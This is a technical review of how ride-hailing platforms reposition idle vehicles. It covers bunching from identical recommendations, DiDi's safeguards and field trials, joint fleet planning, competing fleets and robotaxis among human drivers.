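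Concentrating drivers didn't always make traffic worse. In heavy traffic in Milan, Google Maps and TomTom reduced carbon dioxide emissions by 19% to 22% when everyone used them. In Florence, the benefit peaked when 70% to 80% of drivers followed the advice. In Rome, the best share was between 20% and 70%, and as more drivers used them, several services raised emissions above the level without any app, by up to 9% with Bing Maps. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the cities differed because the apps sent drivers in Rome to major roads that were already busy, but sent drivers in Milan to roads with little traffic. In the example city, advice to go to A likewise helps only while A has spare requests.

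Other simulations differ on how many drivers can follow route advice before the benefits end. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one in which emissions fell when about half of drivers followed the advice but rose when the share was much lower or higher. In another, emissions in congested traffic fell by up to 10% with 90% of drivers on eco-friendly routes. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) simulated traffic using data from Salt Lake City and found that drivers guided by the app saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of emissions. It compared traffic with and without guidance for one group of drivers during the pandemic, when traffic was light, so it doesn't show what happens as more people use the app.

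Cornacchia and colleagues asked the services for routes based on typical traffic, so the advice in their simulation did not respond to the jams it caused. With live data, an app could send later drivers another way. This could reduce the crowding or, if the data arrived late, move it from road to road. Their results are most relevant to a repositioning system that relies on past records, as a value function does.

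Idle vehicles could crowd together more easily than cars that follow route advice. Navigation app users are going to different places, so many of them take different roads, but a repositioning system chooses the destination itself and can send every vehicle to the same one. A driver on a crowded road still arrives, only later, and may be able to turn off at the next junction, whereas a driver who reaches an overcrowded zone may earn nothing there and has to make another empty drive to leave.

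## How can a repositioning algorithm stop its own recommendations from bunching?

Designers of a repositioning system can spread cars out by changing how it picks destinations. Jiao and colleagues describe how DiDi did this in 2021. For small groups of drivers, the company used a method that ignores competition among them. For large groups, it used a simpler, faster version with three safeguards against crowding. It tried both methods with real drivers.

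### Looking two moves ahead

The small-group method starts from the value function, which here estimates a driver's income until midnight. The simplest way to use it is to send the driver to the neighbouring zone with the highest value, allowing for the cost of the drive. But a zone's value is an average over past drivers, including some who found no passenger there and then made a poor next move. DiDi's method replaces that next move with the best one available.

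Leaving out driving costs and the discount for later income, the value of going to zone 1, and on to zone 2 if no request arrives, is

*p*₁ × *V*₁(trip) + (1 − *p*₁) × *V*₂

Here *p*₁ is the chance of a request in zone 1, *V*₁(trip) is what a driver will earn from then on after getting a request there, and *V*₂ is the value of zone 2. Suppose zone X offers a 70% chance of a request, which would bring $98 over the rest of the day, and the best zone next to it is worth $60. X is then worth 0.7 × $98 + 0.3 × $60, or $86.60. Zone Y offers a 50% chance, but a request there brings $100 and the best zone next to it is worth $90, so Y is worth $95 and the method sends the driver there.

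In simulations with ten guided drivers, looking two or three moves ahead raised hourly income by more than 10% over looking one move ahead. Looking four or five moves ahead did worse, because the errors in the estimated chances multiply. DiDi chose to look two moves ahead, which beat the one-move version by 12%, 6% and 15% in three other simulated cities, again with ten guided drivers among hundreds.

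The method ignored other guided cars and was also too slow for a large fleet. Its replacement uses a single neural network to estimate the value of each move directly, and can process about six times as many queries per second. Because all drivers share the network, it can learn from everyone's data and handle drivers starting or stopping work.

### Counting nearby cars and requests

One safeguard is to give the network data on recent supply and demand as well as location and time. For the car's own zone and its six neighbours, the network receives the numbers of idle drivers, requests, and requests without a driver over the last ten minutes. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each input, directs the network towards neighbouring zones with many requests.

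The estimated value of a zone can now fall when the zone fills up. But two cars in the same zone receive the same counts, so they still get the same recommendation.

### Drawing destinations by chance

To separate cars with identical inputs, the large-group method uses a randomised policy, which draws each car's destination by chance. The softmax formula turns the values into probabilities:

*P*(*k*) = exp(*q*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ⱼ)

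where *q*ₖ is the value of destination *k* and the sum runs over all the destinations the car could choose. Better destinations get higher probabilities, and the formula also works with negative values.

In the example city, 100 vehicles face 60 requests at $20 in zone A and 30 at $15 in zone B. With values of 20 and 15, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 99%. The fleet would serve about 61 of the 90 passengers, only about one more than if every vehicle went to A. The result depends on the unit of the values, because the formula responds to the difference between them. In tens of dollars, the values are 2 and 1.5, and the probability of choosing A drops to 62%.

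Dividing all values by a number, usually called the temperature, can therefore set the spread. A temperature of about 8.1 gives A a probability of 65%, which sends an average of 65 vehicles there, in the middle of the best range of 60 to 70. The formula in Jiao and colleagues' paper has no temperature, so the spread depends on the scale of the learned values.

Because the draws are independent, the number of vehicles in A varies around 65 from round to round, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.65 × 0.35), or about 4.8. It falls outside the range of 60 to 70 in about a quarter of rounds, usually by a small amount. With ten times as many vehicles and requests, it would fall outside the equivalent range, 600 to 700, in only about one round in a thousand.

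Drawing each car's destination independently works less well for small zones. If a zone needs four cars and many cars each have a small chance of going there, so that four go on average, it will get at most two or at least six about 45% of the time. A platform could avoid this by assigning destinations from a fixed list, with 65 entries for A and 35 for B, but it would then have to keep track of the recommendations it had already made, which independent draws don't require.

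A more serious weakness is that the formula ignores the number of requests in each zone. If A had 30 requests and B had 60, instead of the reverse, and the values stayed at 20 and 15, the formula would still send 65 vehicles to A. The fleet would then serve about 65 passengers instead of 90.

Self-employed drivers sent to B also have a reason to ignore the draw, because they could still earn more in A.

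### Marking down crowded zones

The remaining safeguard lowers the value of a zone that already has too many cars. If the supply-demand gap *g*ₖ is the number of idle vehicles minus the number of requests in zone *k*, so that a positive gap means spare cars, the adjusted value is

*q*′ₖ = *q*ₖ − *α* × *g*ₖ if *g*ₖ is greater than *β*, and *q*ₖ otherwise

Jiao and colleagues write the term with a plus sign and don't say which way they count the gap. They call the term a penalty and say it can make values negative, which fits the version above. The threshold *β* stops the system from reacting to small, short-lived gaps. In their simulations, the best settings were *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 17.

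With these settings, the penalty starts suddenly. Seventeen spare cars don't change a zone's value, but an eighteenth lowers it by 3.6, which divides the zone's weight in the softmax formula by about 37.

The penalty moves vehicles in the right direction, but it doesn't set how many should go. Suppose all 100 vehicles in the example city are in A. The gap is 40, so the penalty is 8 and A's value drops from 20 to 12, below B's 15. The softmax formula then sends about 95 vehicles to B, which has only 30 requests.

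This danger is smaller when only a few cars choose at a time. DiDi's cars finish their trips at different moments, and the system usually moves a car only after it has been idle for five to ten minutes, so later cars can respond to counts that earlier ones have changed. Jiao and colleagues consider the penalty a looser form of assigning idle cars to zones that are short of them, and less sensitive to errors in the counts.

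### What the simulations measured

DiDi tested the safeguards separately in its own simulator, then compared the complete method with a simpler bandit algorithm, which tracks the average return of each possible move and favours those that have done well.

| Comparison | Guided vehicles | Effect on hourly income |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw instead of the highest value | 1,600 | About 10% higher |
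| With counts of nearby cars and requests instead of without | 3,200 | Higher between 3 and 5 pm |
| With the penalty for crowded zones instead of without | 3,200 | Higher in the first hour |
| Complete method instead of the bandit algorithm | 3,200 | More than 5% higher |

The gain from randomising is the most direct evidence that identical recommendations had been costing drivers money. In the example city, replacing identical recommendations with a 65% draw raises income by about 36%, compared with 10% in the simulation. The simulated gain is smaller because the cars start in many different zones, so fewer of them receive the same recommendation. However, the test added randomness only to the two-move method. Jiao and colleagues expected the large-group method to benefit equally but did not test this.

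The evidence for the other safeguards is narrower. The test of the counts covered 11 am to 7 pm, but the reported result is for the two hours in which the counts made the most difference. The result for the penalty covers one hour in which no drivers started or stopped work.

### Sixty-one drivers

DiDi first tried the two-move method on 61 experienced drivers in three cities for two weeks. It randomly assigned them either to receive recommendations or to choose for themselves. Across all drivers, the guided group earned up to 2.6% more per hour.

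The better-known gains of 6.1% and 13.1% come from two of the cities and exclude drivers who received priority in matching because of their high service scores. Drivers without priority probably spend more time idle, so the advice has more chances to help them. In the third city, where requests were more plentiful, the gain was smaller. But the samples are small, since 61 drivers across three cities is only about ten per group in each city, even before any are excluded.

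The drivers could refuse moves, so DiDi paid them for each one they completed. They earned a further reward on days when they were online for at least five hours between 11 am and 7 pm and missed no more than three moves. The income figures include only drivers who met the daily requirements. Since the other group had no moves to miss, excluding drivers this way would make the guided group look better if drivers tended to give up on days when the advice was working badly.

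Among drivers who received guidance, those who followed it closely earned 9% more per hour than those who didn't. Jiao and colleagues take this as support for the algorithm, but the drivers who followed it closely might simply be more diligent and earn more even without it. The trial was also too small to test for bunching.

### Twelve hundred drivers

The trial of the large-group method involved about 1,200 drivers in three other cities, which the paper calls K, F and M.

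| City | Guided drivers | Share of the city's vehicles | Hourly income | Share of time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 300 | About 1% | +3.1% | +3.5 percentage points |
| F | 300 | About 1% | +6.8% | +3.8 percentage points |
| M | 600 | About 11% | No overall figure | No overall figure |

In cities K and F, DiDi recruited the guided drivers and then selected comparison drivers with similar service scores and working hours from the general driver population. The two groups' earnings were also similar. To test whether the gains could be due to chance, Jiao and colleagues drew 5,000 random comparison groups of the same size. In both cities, the guided group's income was outside the range that contained 95% of the random groups' incomes.

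This makes luck in the choice of comparison drivers an unlikely explanation. But drivers who volunteer for a paid programme may differ from those who don't, and the payments themselves may have changed how they worked. Hourly income counts fares, so the rewards don't directly inflate it, though a driver who is paid to complete moves may take fewer breaks while logged in, which also raises fares per hour. The measure also doesn't deduct fuel for the extra driving.

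City M had the better comparison group, a random selection of drivers who had also shown interest in taking part. It was also the only city where guided drivers made up enough of the vehicles to crowd one another easily. Jiao and colleagues show that more guided drivers than comparison drivers were in M's higher income brackets, and they describe the difference as larger than in K. The result therefore looks favourable, but they give no overall percentage for M, where it would have been most informative about bunching.

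### Did other drivers lose?

The guided drivers may have earned more by serving passengers who would otherwise have gone without a ride, or by reaching passengers before other drivers did. The trials can't show which. If 1% of drivers gain 6.8% entirely at the expense of the other 99%, the others lose an average of only 0.07%, far too little to notice. Even with 11% of drivers guided, as in M, a 5% gain would reduce the others' earnings by only about 0.6%.

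Jiao and colleagues argue that the guided drivers in K and F had a limited effect on the comparison group because they were a small share of all drivers. That makes the measured income difference more trustworthy, but it doesn't show where the extra fares came from. Drawing many comparison groups doesn't show this either, because they all worked in the same city as the guided drivers. The paper reports no change in the number of passengers served or in their waiting times.

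A platform can test a repositioning policy by switching it on and off for everyone and comparing the city's totals. DiDi ran a similar test in 2026 on a policy that briefly holds requests before matching them. *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026) describes the 28-day trial in five Brazilian cities, with about 100,000 requests a day, which alternated between the new policy and the old one every 30 minutes. The measures included completed trips, driver income and cancellations. A repositioning trial would need longer periods, because a car that moves at 2:55 is still in its new zone when the policy switches at 3:00.

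To test whether the safeguards prevent bunching, such a trial would also have to guide a large share of drivers both with and without them. DiDi made that comparison only in simulation.

### Coordinating only where it is needed

DiDi's large-group method picks every destination at random, even when there is no risk of crowding. *Learn to Earn* uses training to find where giving drivers the same recommendation would cause an imbalance, and gives some drivers a different recommendation only in those cases.

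Each round of training simulates a day of New York taxi trips. Afterwards, the system calculates the gap in every zone for every five-minute period, again as vehicles minus requests, and sets gaps smaller than two to zero. It pairs each zone that has spare vehicles with zones that are short of them and within reach in time. It then chooses how many vehicles to send along each connection so as to maximise the total of

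vehicles sent × (value of waiting there − cost of the drive − value of waiting here)

It can't send more vehicles than a zone has to spare, or more than the destination lacks.

The degree of coordination is the share of drivers in a zone who follow this plan instead of the common recommendation. After each round, it moves 1% of the way towards the share of the zone's vehicles that were surplus. In the paper's printed algorithm, the number is instead the share of drivers who act independently, but only the first meaning fits this update.

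Suppose all 100 vehicles in the example city are in A. Forty are surplus, so the degree of coordination approaches 40%. B lacks 30 vehicles, so the plan sends 30 of the surplus 40 there, and a driver who follows the plan has a 75% chance of going to B. On average, 40% × 75%, or 30%, of the drivers leave, which produces the best split of 70 vehicles in A and 30 in B. Unlike the softmax formula, the rule bases the number of drivers it moves on the size of the gap. Each driver's move is still random, so the exact number varies.

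However, the method may not stay at the best split, because it compares average earnings. In the example city, with 100 vehicles in A, waiting there is worth $12 and waiting in B is worth $15, so the plan sends drivers to B. Once fewer than 80 are left in A, waiting there is worth more than $15, and the plan sends nobody. The method would therefore tend towards the wasteful equilibrium of 80 vehicles in A and 20 in B. *Learn to Earn* also has a version that maximises the number of requests served. It gives every connection the same value and would keep sending drivers to B until it had all 30.

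According to the paper, that version can lower drivers' earnings per ride by more than $1, but drivers do not necessarily earn less overall. In the example city, moving from the equilibrium to the best split lowers earnings per ride from $18.75 to $18.33 but raises each driver's earnings from $15 to $16.50.

In a simulation with 5,000 taxis and more than 232,000 rides from a Monday in September 2015, the earnings version served about 95% of requests. Drivers earned up to $535 a day on average. Earnings rose noticeably when coordination began partway through training, which is the best evidence that coordination helps.

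The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because the requests are trips that real taxis completed, so the test leaves out people who failed to find a taxi. A simulated taxi can also immediately serve any passenger in its zone, although the zones are about two miles across. The paper's comparison with two rival methods is weak, since the researchers' versions of those methods learned only to tell drivers to wait, and drivers lost about $20 a day.

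Once trained, the system relies on the usual pattern of demand and doesn't use current counts. This works on ordinary days. A policy trained on one Tuesday also did well on other Tuesdays with different numbers of rides and taxis, except when there were far fewer taxis than in training. But the system can't respond to a railway breakdown, whereas DiDi's method can as soon as the resulting requests appear in its counts.

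### When drivers lose trust in the advice

A later paper, *Vehicle Rebalancing Under Adherence Uncertainty* (Brar, Su and colleagues, 2024), simulates 3,000 Manhattan taxis whose drivers may refuse repositioning advice. It compares several kinds of advice with giving none. In one version of the simulation, drivers' trust in the advice stays fixed. In the other, trust rises when a driver who followed the advice finds a passenger and falls when that driver finds none.

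| Advice to drivers | Change in requests served, fixed trust | Change in requests served, changing trust |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a random zone | −7,674 | −6,481 |
| Go to a zone with high demand | −33,615 | +2,073 |
| Spread out in proportion to demand | +106,192 | +116,662 |
| Go to busy zones, with a limit on oversupply | +148,253 | +160,148 |
| Brar and colleagues' method | +188,977 | +202,947 |

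With fixed trust, sending drivers to the busiest zones served fewer passengers than random advice or no advice. Limiting how many drivers went there turned the loss into a large gain. The simple proportional rule also did well. In the example city, it would send about 67 vehicles to A and 33 to B, which is within the best range.

When drivers' trust in the advice could change, telling them to go to the busiest zones worked about as well as giving no advice. Drivers who found no passengers stopped following the advice and went back to their own, more varied choices. Refusals can therefore limit the damage from a bad recommendation, but they also make a good one less reliable. For example, five drivers who always accept will all go, but if ten drivers each have a 50% chance of accepting, five will go on average and the actual number will often be three or seven.

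Brar and colleagues therefore account for each driver's estimated chance of accepting a recommendation and penalise plans whose results are uncertain. The uncertainty penalty accounts for only a small part of the gain because, with trust fixed, the method served 183,246 additional requests without it. Their abstract reports a 26.72% improvement in served demand over earlier strategies. That figure compares the two largest gains in the last column, 202,947 and 160,148, so total passengers served rose by a smaller percentage.

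### Is randomness enough?

Vans that redistribute shared bicycles have the same problem as idle cars, because vans that share a learned policy tend to make the same move. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Value Decomposition*, start the vans in different parts of a district and add random noise to the neural network's internal description of each van, so two vans in nearly the same situation can act differently. In simulations with London data, this improved results in every case tested.

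The same simulations suggest that variety can't replace coordination. All the learning methods in the comparison used the noise and the separate starting points, including one in which each van learned independently. The independent vans still interfered with one another, even in a very small fleet. With each station 20% full at the start, doubling their number from two to four per district increased total bicycle rentals only from 7,023 to 7,037. For vans trained to raise the total together, the same doubling increased rentals from 7,224 to 7,335.

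Another recent approach changes the demand forecast used to choose moves. *Multistage Contextual Optimization for Vehicle Repositioning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the forecast to produce good repositioning decisions over several stages, rather than only to be accurate. On New York data, this increased business benefit by 7.7% to 9.1%. The same repositioning policy did better with this forecast than with the actual demand. This may be because the forecast can offset the policy's mistakes, for example by understating demand in a zone where the policy would otherwise send too many cars.

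## Does planning the whole fleet together solve the problem?

A planner that chooses the moves of all vehicles together can end the crowding in the example city, because it evaluates each move by how much it adds to the whole fleet's earnings. In a real city, the result also depends on forecasts, whether drivers follow the plan, and vehicles outside the fleet.

### Choosing how many cars to send

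Joint planning starts with a forecast of the requests in each zone over the next period. The planner, normally a computer program, then counts the vehicles that will be in each zone without further moves. These include vehicles already driving there and those about to drop off a passenger. It then chooses how many idle vehicles to send from each zone to every other so as to maximise

fares from requests served − cost of empty drives

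The number of requests served in a zone is its number of requests or its number of vehicles, whichever is smaller.

The example city has 60 requests at $20 in zone A and 30 at $15 in zone B. Suppose all 100 vehicles are in A and an empty drive to B costs $2. The first 30 vehicles to leave each add $13 to the fleet's earnings, because each earns $15 in B and the 70 vehicles left in A can still serve all 60 requests there. A 31st would find no request in B and would lose $2, so the planner sends exactly 30, one for each request.

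The planner uses the same calculation to remove the waste at the equilibrium of 80 vehicles in A and 20 in B. Moving one vehicle from A to B would lose no revenue in A and add $15 in B, so the planner moves ten.

The planner must count vehicles on the road as part of the supply at their destination. If it ran again while the 30 vehicles were still driving to B, and counted only those already there, it would send A's last ten spare vehicles to B too.

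### Too few cars to serve everyone

The example covers only one round, so its plan can ignore where passengers take the cars. *Empty-car Routing in Ridesharing Systems* (Braverman, Dai and colleagues, 2016) plans for a continuous flow of trips. In its model, a passenger who finds no car in the zone leaves. A fixed rule determines what share of cars wait in the zone where they dropped off their passengers and what share drive empty to each of the other zones.

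They illustrate this with 1,200 cars and two zones. In each unit of time, 800 passengers want to go from zone 1 to zone 2, and 400 want to go the other way. Every trip takes one unit.

| Share of cars that return empty from zone 2 | Served in zone 1 | Served in zone 2 | Total passengers served |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 800 |
| One third | 73% | 98% | 976 |
| Half | 75% | 75% | 896 |

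Sending back half of the cars instead of a third serves about 12 more passengers in zone 1 but about 92 fewer in zone 2. The extra cars drive out of zone 2 without passengers, even though people there want to make the same trip. Some earlier planning methods gave every zone the same chance of a ride. That works when cars are plentiful, but here it would serve 80 fewer passengers per unit of time.

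Finding the best shares exactly is hard, and standard software failed to do it even with two zones. Braverman and colleagues therefore used a fluid model, which treats cars and passengers as continuous flows. This turns the problem into a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

In the two-zone case, every car that takes a passenger to zone 2 must come back, with or without a passenger, so 1,200 cars can support 600 trips in each direction. Of the 600 cars that return, 400 can carry passengers and 200, or one third, must drive empty, so the fleet serves 1,000 passengers. Braverman and colleagues prove that no rule can beat the fluid figure, even one that reacts to the cars' current positions. The fixed rule approaches this limit as cars and requests increase together. With 1,200 cars it falls 2.4% short, because passengers arrive irregularly.

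They also simulated nine zones based on DiDi data, in which three zones had been short of cars on most evenings. The fixed plan outperformed two rules that used the cars' live positions. The first rule sent each car to the zone with the fewest empty cars per request, counting cars already on their way there. This rule worked best when a car left its zone only if another had less than about half as many empty cars per request. The second rule sent each car wherever it would find its next passenger soonest, much as a well-informed, self-interested driver would. These results are good evidence for joint planning under steady conditions, but the fixed plan had the advantage of being based on known request rates and travel times.

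### Replanning and forecast errors

When demand changes, fixed shares go out of date. Braverman and colleagues propose planning for predicted changes, so that cars set off before the rush hour starts. Kleywegt and Shao (2021), in *Optimizing Pricing, Repositioning, En-Route Time, and Idle Time in Ride-Hailing Systems*, instead compute a target distribution of cars. At regular intervals, a linear programme uses the cars' current positions to choose moves towards the target. In their simulations, fixed shares and regular replanning both earned close to the best possible revenue, but replanning kept the system steadier.

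Kleywegt and Shao's model also includes the drive to the passenger, which Braverman and colleagues leave out. If a plan leaves almost no car idle, requests may go to distant cars, which then spend more time driving to passengers and less time carrying them (a "wild goose chase"). Kleywegt and Shao found that plans that ignored the drive to the passenger did little harm when demand was low and balanced, but did badly when it was high and unbalanced. It therefore helps to keep a few more cars in a zone than it has requests.

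Spare vehicles also protect against wrong forecasts. Suppose the forecast for B is 30 requests, but the true number could be from 20 to 40. A plan based on the single forecast sends 30 of A's 40 spare vehicles, while one that guards against a shortage sends all 40. If 40 requests appear, the ten extra vehicles earn $130 after driving costs, but if only 20 appear, they lose $20 in driving costs.

*Robust Vehicle Rebalancing with Deep Uncertainty in Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2025) uses a neural network to forecast a range of demand. The planner then looks for moves that work well across that range. The paper describes the results as competitive with those of other optimisation methods and faster to compute. The plan can still fail if demand falls outside the range, as it might after a railway breakdown.

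### Learning to plan

Looking further ahead makes planning much harder, since each move affects where cars will be an hour later. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator, can account for these later effects. But one program that chose every car's move would have too many combinations to consider. In a simulator that DiDi researchers built from the company's data, an average of 5,356 cars were waiting for instructions every ten minutes. If each has seven possible moves, the number of combinations has more than 4,500 digits.

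*Efficient Collaborative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Fleet Management* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by treating each vehicle as a separate learner. All vehicles share one neural network, which receives the number of vehicles and requests in every zone. A vehicle may move only to a zone whose estimated value is at least as high as its current zone's, so vehicles don't pointlessly swap places. Each vehicle's reward is the average revenue of all vehicles that arrive in the same zone, so the reward is lower when too many vehicles go there.

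Rewarding vehicles with average earnings discourages herding, but it leads to the wasteful equilibrium. Lin and colleagues give an example with two vehicles in a zone where one request is worth 10, next to a zone where one request is worth 100. The best plan sends one vehicle to the second zone and earns 110. But if both go, each receives an average of 50, which is more than the 10 it would earn by staying, so both learn to go and the fleet earns only 100. Even vehicles owned by one company can therefore overcrowd a busy zone if the company trains them on average earnings.

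To improve on this, Lin and colleagues added a linear-programming step that sets how many vehicles go in each direction. It maximises the total learned value of the destinations minus driving costs. On its own, this would also send every vehicle to the best zone nearby, because the learned values stay the same however many vehicles go. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty, *λ* times the squared difference between the numbers of vehicles and expected requests in each group of neighbouring zones.

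In the example city, with values of $20 and $15, no driving costs and a separate penalty for each zone, this puts 65 + 1.25/*λ* vehicles in A. A *λ* of 0.25 gives the best split of 70 and 30, while a *λ* of 0.05 puts 90 in A. The planner controls all the vehicles in both cases, but it prevents crowding only if its objective gives enough weight to how vehicles affect one another. Lin and colleagues report that the version with this step performed best in their simulations.

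### A limit on concentration

For very large fleets, planners can use mean-field control. It resembles the mean-field model that Li and colleagues built for competing drivers, except that the vehicles share a goal. A program learns one rule for choosing where a vehicle should go, given its position and the distribution of the fleet. The program can then predict how the fleet will be distributed if every vehicle follows the rule.

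Planning the whole fleet together makes it possible to limit concentration directly. *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2024) applies such a limit in a simulation of evening rush hours in Shenzhen, based on vehicle data from 2016. The program chose moves every 15 minutes for three hours. It aimed to make the distribution of vehicles resemble that of requests, while keeping the vehicles' entropy at 85% of its maximum or higher. Entropy measures how evenly the vehicles are spread and is highest when they are uniformly distributed.

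At first, the program had no information about how trips and traffic would move the vehicles. After 80 simulated days, it did about as well as a version given this information from the start, and it kept the fleet's entropy above the limit. With the limit, more vehicles went to residential areas in the north-west and north-east than without it.

The limit mainly guarantees service in quiet areas. The entropy of the requests was only 67% of the maximum, so the vehicles had to spread out more evenly than the passengers. With two zones, an 85% limit would allow at most 72 of 100 vehicles in one zone. In the example city, this rules out the equilibrium, which puts 80 vehicles in one zone, and permits the best split, which puts 70 there. But if A had 90 requests and B had ten, the same limit would leave 18 passengers in A without a ride and 18 vehicles idle in B. Jusup and colleagues measured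 how closely vehicles matched demand, not how many passengers got a ride, so the number of trips lost because of the limit is unknown.

### When drivers refuse

A platform can plan moves for self-employed drivers, but the drivers may have good reason to refuse them. In the simulation by Wang and Fielbaum, a driver who accepts a repositioning offer can't take a passenger on the way, and so may lose a fare. A driver who moves on their own initiative isn't paid for the drive but stays available.

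If drivers in the example city accept 45% of recommendations and the platform asks 30 of them to go to B, only 13 or 14 will go. To move 30 on average, the platform would have to ask 67. It can also try to make recommendations that drivers are more likely to accept.

For *i-Rebalance*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) interviewed 99 DiDi drivers to find out what makes them accept a recommendation. Each driver looked at a map of 25 squares, imagined being in the middle with an empty car, and ranked the nearest nine squares, including their own, by where they would prefer to go next. They then accepted or refused a series of recommendations with different expected incomes. Drivers were more likely to accept if they liked the destination, expected to earn more there, or said they usually followed the platform's instructions. Moving a destination one place down a driver's ranking had about the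 same effect on acceptance as lowering the expected income by 1.5 yuan.

Chen and colleagues used these answers to simulate 500 taxis in Chengdu. Their system advises drivers one at a time. It uses each driver's past routes to predict which squares they prefer, and updates the supply-demand gaps after each driver accepts or refuses.

| Method | Drivers' total income, compared with no advice | Requests served | Recommendations accepted |
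|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 72.2% | – |
| Random neighbouring square | +3.0% | 73.6% | 48% |
| Neighbouring square with most demand | +1.8% | 73.1% | 45% |
| Joint plan that ignores preferences | +3.0% | 73.5% | 45% |
| Advice based on what most drivers like | +9.0% | 77.3% | 66% |
| *i-Rebalance* | +10.0% | 78.4% | 84% |

The joint plan raised income no more than random advice did, but it used about a fifth fewer moves. This was only one simple planning method, so the result does not show that joint planning is useless whenever drivers can refuse.

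It is also unclear how much of *i-Rebalance*'s gain comes from personal advice. A version that ignored drivers' preferences still raised income by 9.4%, with 68% of recommendations accepted. Advising drivers in random order raised income by 9.8%, but choosing all destinations in a zone at once raised it by only 3.2%. This suggests advising drivers one at a time mattered most, perhaps because the system can adjust to each refusal before advising the next driver. However, another learning method that took earlier drivers' moves into account gained only 2.5%. The simulation also assumes drivers behave as they said they would in the interviews.

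Brar and colleagues' planner, which accounts for each driver's chance of refusing, also served more passengers than the simpler kinds of advice they tested. *Mean-Field Control of Adherence in Participation-Coupled Vehicle Rebalancing Systems* (2026) adds driver compliance to mean-field control, so a planner can account for refusals without modelling every driver separately.

### Several companies, each with its own plan

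A company that plans its whole fleet avoids taking fares from its own cars, but it still gains by taking them from rivals. Suppose two equal companies share the 100 vehicles in the example city, and driving is free. At the best split, a company that moves a vehicle from B to A gives up $15 in B. The vehicle would earn about $17 on average in A, but about half of that would come from the company's own cars there. The company would net less than $9 in A, so it leaves the vehicle in B.

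This holds for up to eight equal companies, so competition among a few large fleets would cause no crowding in this city. With ten companies, 72 vehicles go to A and two passengers in B miss a ride. With 20 companies, 76 go to A and six miss a ride. As the number of companies grows, the result approaches the equilibrium for independent drivers, where 80 vehicles go to A.

Small fleets also have trouble competing in busy areas. *Strategic Dispatching Equilibrium under Competition in Multi-Regional Ride-Hailing Markets* (Chen and Geroliminis, 2026) models two companies that divide their cars between a congested city centre and a second zone with half as much demand. Passengers choose between the companies and public transport, and a company with more idle cars in a zone offers shorter waits there. At equilibrium, the smaller company stays out of the centre until its fleet is large enough.

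| Total vehicles of both companies | Share the smaller company needs to serve both zones | Number of vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.6% | 38 |
| 300 | 13.7% | 41 |
| 200 | 22.9% | 46 |

The shares differ widely, but the number of vehicles is always around 40. If a company with fewer cars divided them between the two zones, waits would be long in both.

The two companies together served the most passengers, and made the most profit, when their fleets were about equal. But the model's formula for passengers' choices counts each company as a separate alternative to public transport, so splitting a fleet in two can attract passengers even if nobody's wait gets shorter. The result therefore doesn't show that competition works better than a joint plan. Chen and Geroliminis limit the finding to this formula and the numbers they chose.

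To measure what competition costs, one has to compare it with a central plan. Maljkovic, Nilsson and Geroliminis (2025), in *Resource-Splitting Games with Tullock-Based Lossy Contests*, did this for three companies with 200, 500 and 1,000 electric cars in four zones. If a zone offers a potential profit of *W* and the companies place *X* cars there, they collect

*W* × *X* / (*X* + *ε*)

and divide it in proportion to their cars. The number *ε* represents business lost because there are too few cars. If *ε* is 100 and the companies place 900 cars in the zone, they collect 90% of the potential profit. Each company also pays to charge its cars, and charging costs most in the most lucrative zone.

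That zone offered 54% of the total potential profit. With charging costs at their basic level, the companies placed 55% of their cars there (928 of 1,700). A central planner would place fewer, because extra cars in a well-supplied zone mostly reduce the profit of the other cars there. If *ε* were small and equal in all zones and charging were free, the planner would place cars in proportion to the square root of each zone's potential profit, with about 39% in the most lucrative zone.

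Maljkovic and colleagues varied the cost of charging from a tenth of the basic level to 12 times that level. As the cost rose, so did the computed price of anarchy, here the ratio of the companies' total profit under the central plan to their total profit at equilibrium. Crowding wastes more money when the cars in the crowded zone are expensive to charge. The central plan mostly benefited the largest company. The other two often earned more under competition, so they would have little reason to join a common plan unless the largest company compensated them.

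### Robotaxis among human drivers

A platform may control its robotaxis completely while human drivers on the same app decide for themselves, so a robotaxi's effect depends on how the human drivers respond. *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Ride-Hailing Platforms with Strategic Human Drivers* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a morning rush hour in which every passenger is going to the business district. Half the passengers start in the business district and half in a residential district. All trips pay the same and take the same time, and the empty drive back to the residential district takes as long as a trip.

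Suppose each trip takes 15 minutes, and 100 passengers in each district request a trip every 15 minutes. A driver who stays in the business district can earn a fare every 15 minutes if there is no queue. A driver who serves the residential district needs 30 minutes per fare, including the empty drive. Human drivers therefore stay in the business district until the wait there reaches 15 minutes, which happens when it has 200 drivers. Others leave for the residential district only after that. The platform now adds one robotaxi and gives it passengers without making it queue.

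| Human drivers | Extra passengers per hour if the robotaxi serves the business district | Extra passengers per hour if it serves the residential district |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 2 |
| 150 | 0 | 2 |
| 300 | 4 | 2 |
| 450 | 0 | 0 |

With 150 human drivers, a robotaxi in the business district only lengthens the human drivers' queue. With 300, the robotaxi takes as many passengers there as two human drivers, who each spend half their time waiting. Those two leave for the residential district, where each serves two passengers an hour. The platform can therefore serve more people in the residential district by putting its robotaxi in the business district. With 450 human drivers, everyone gets a ride even without the robotaxi.

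The obvious policy, "AV-first", is therefore risky. The platform sends its robotaxis wherever they earn most and leaves the remaining requests to human drivers. This is the best policy if the robotaxis can serve everyone, or if human drivers serve all the remaining requests. Otherwise, the platform may earn more by leaving convenient trips to human drivers and sending robotaxis to places that human drivers avoid. It may even gain by withholding requests from human drivers, as under admission control. Gao, Wu and colleagues prove that AV-first costs the platform at most 20% of its profit when there are two zones. Their simulations suggest the same limit holds for larger networks, but they have not proved it.

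## What should drivers be told, and what changes when AI agents read it?

A platform can't order self-employed drivers to follow a joint plan, but it can choose what they see before they decide where to go. The map it shows them may affect whether they spread out or bunch together.

### Demand and unmet demand

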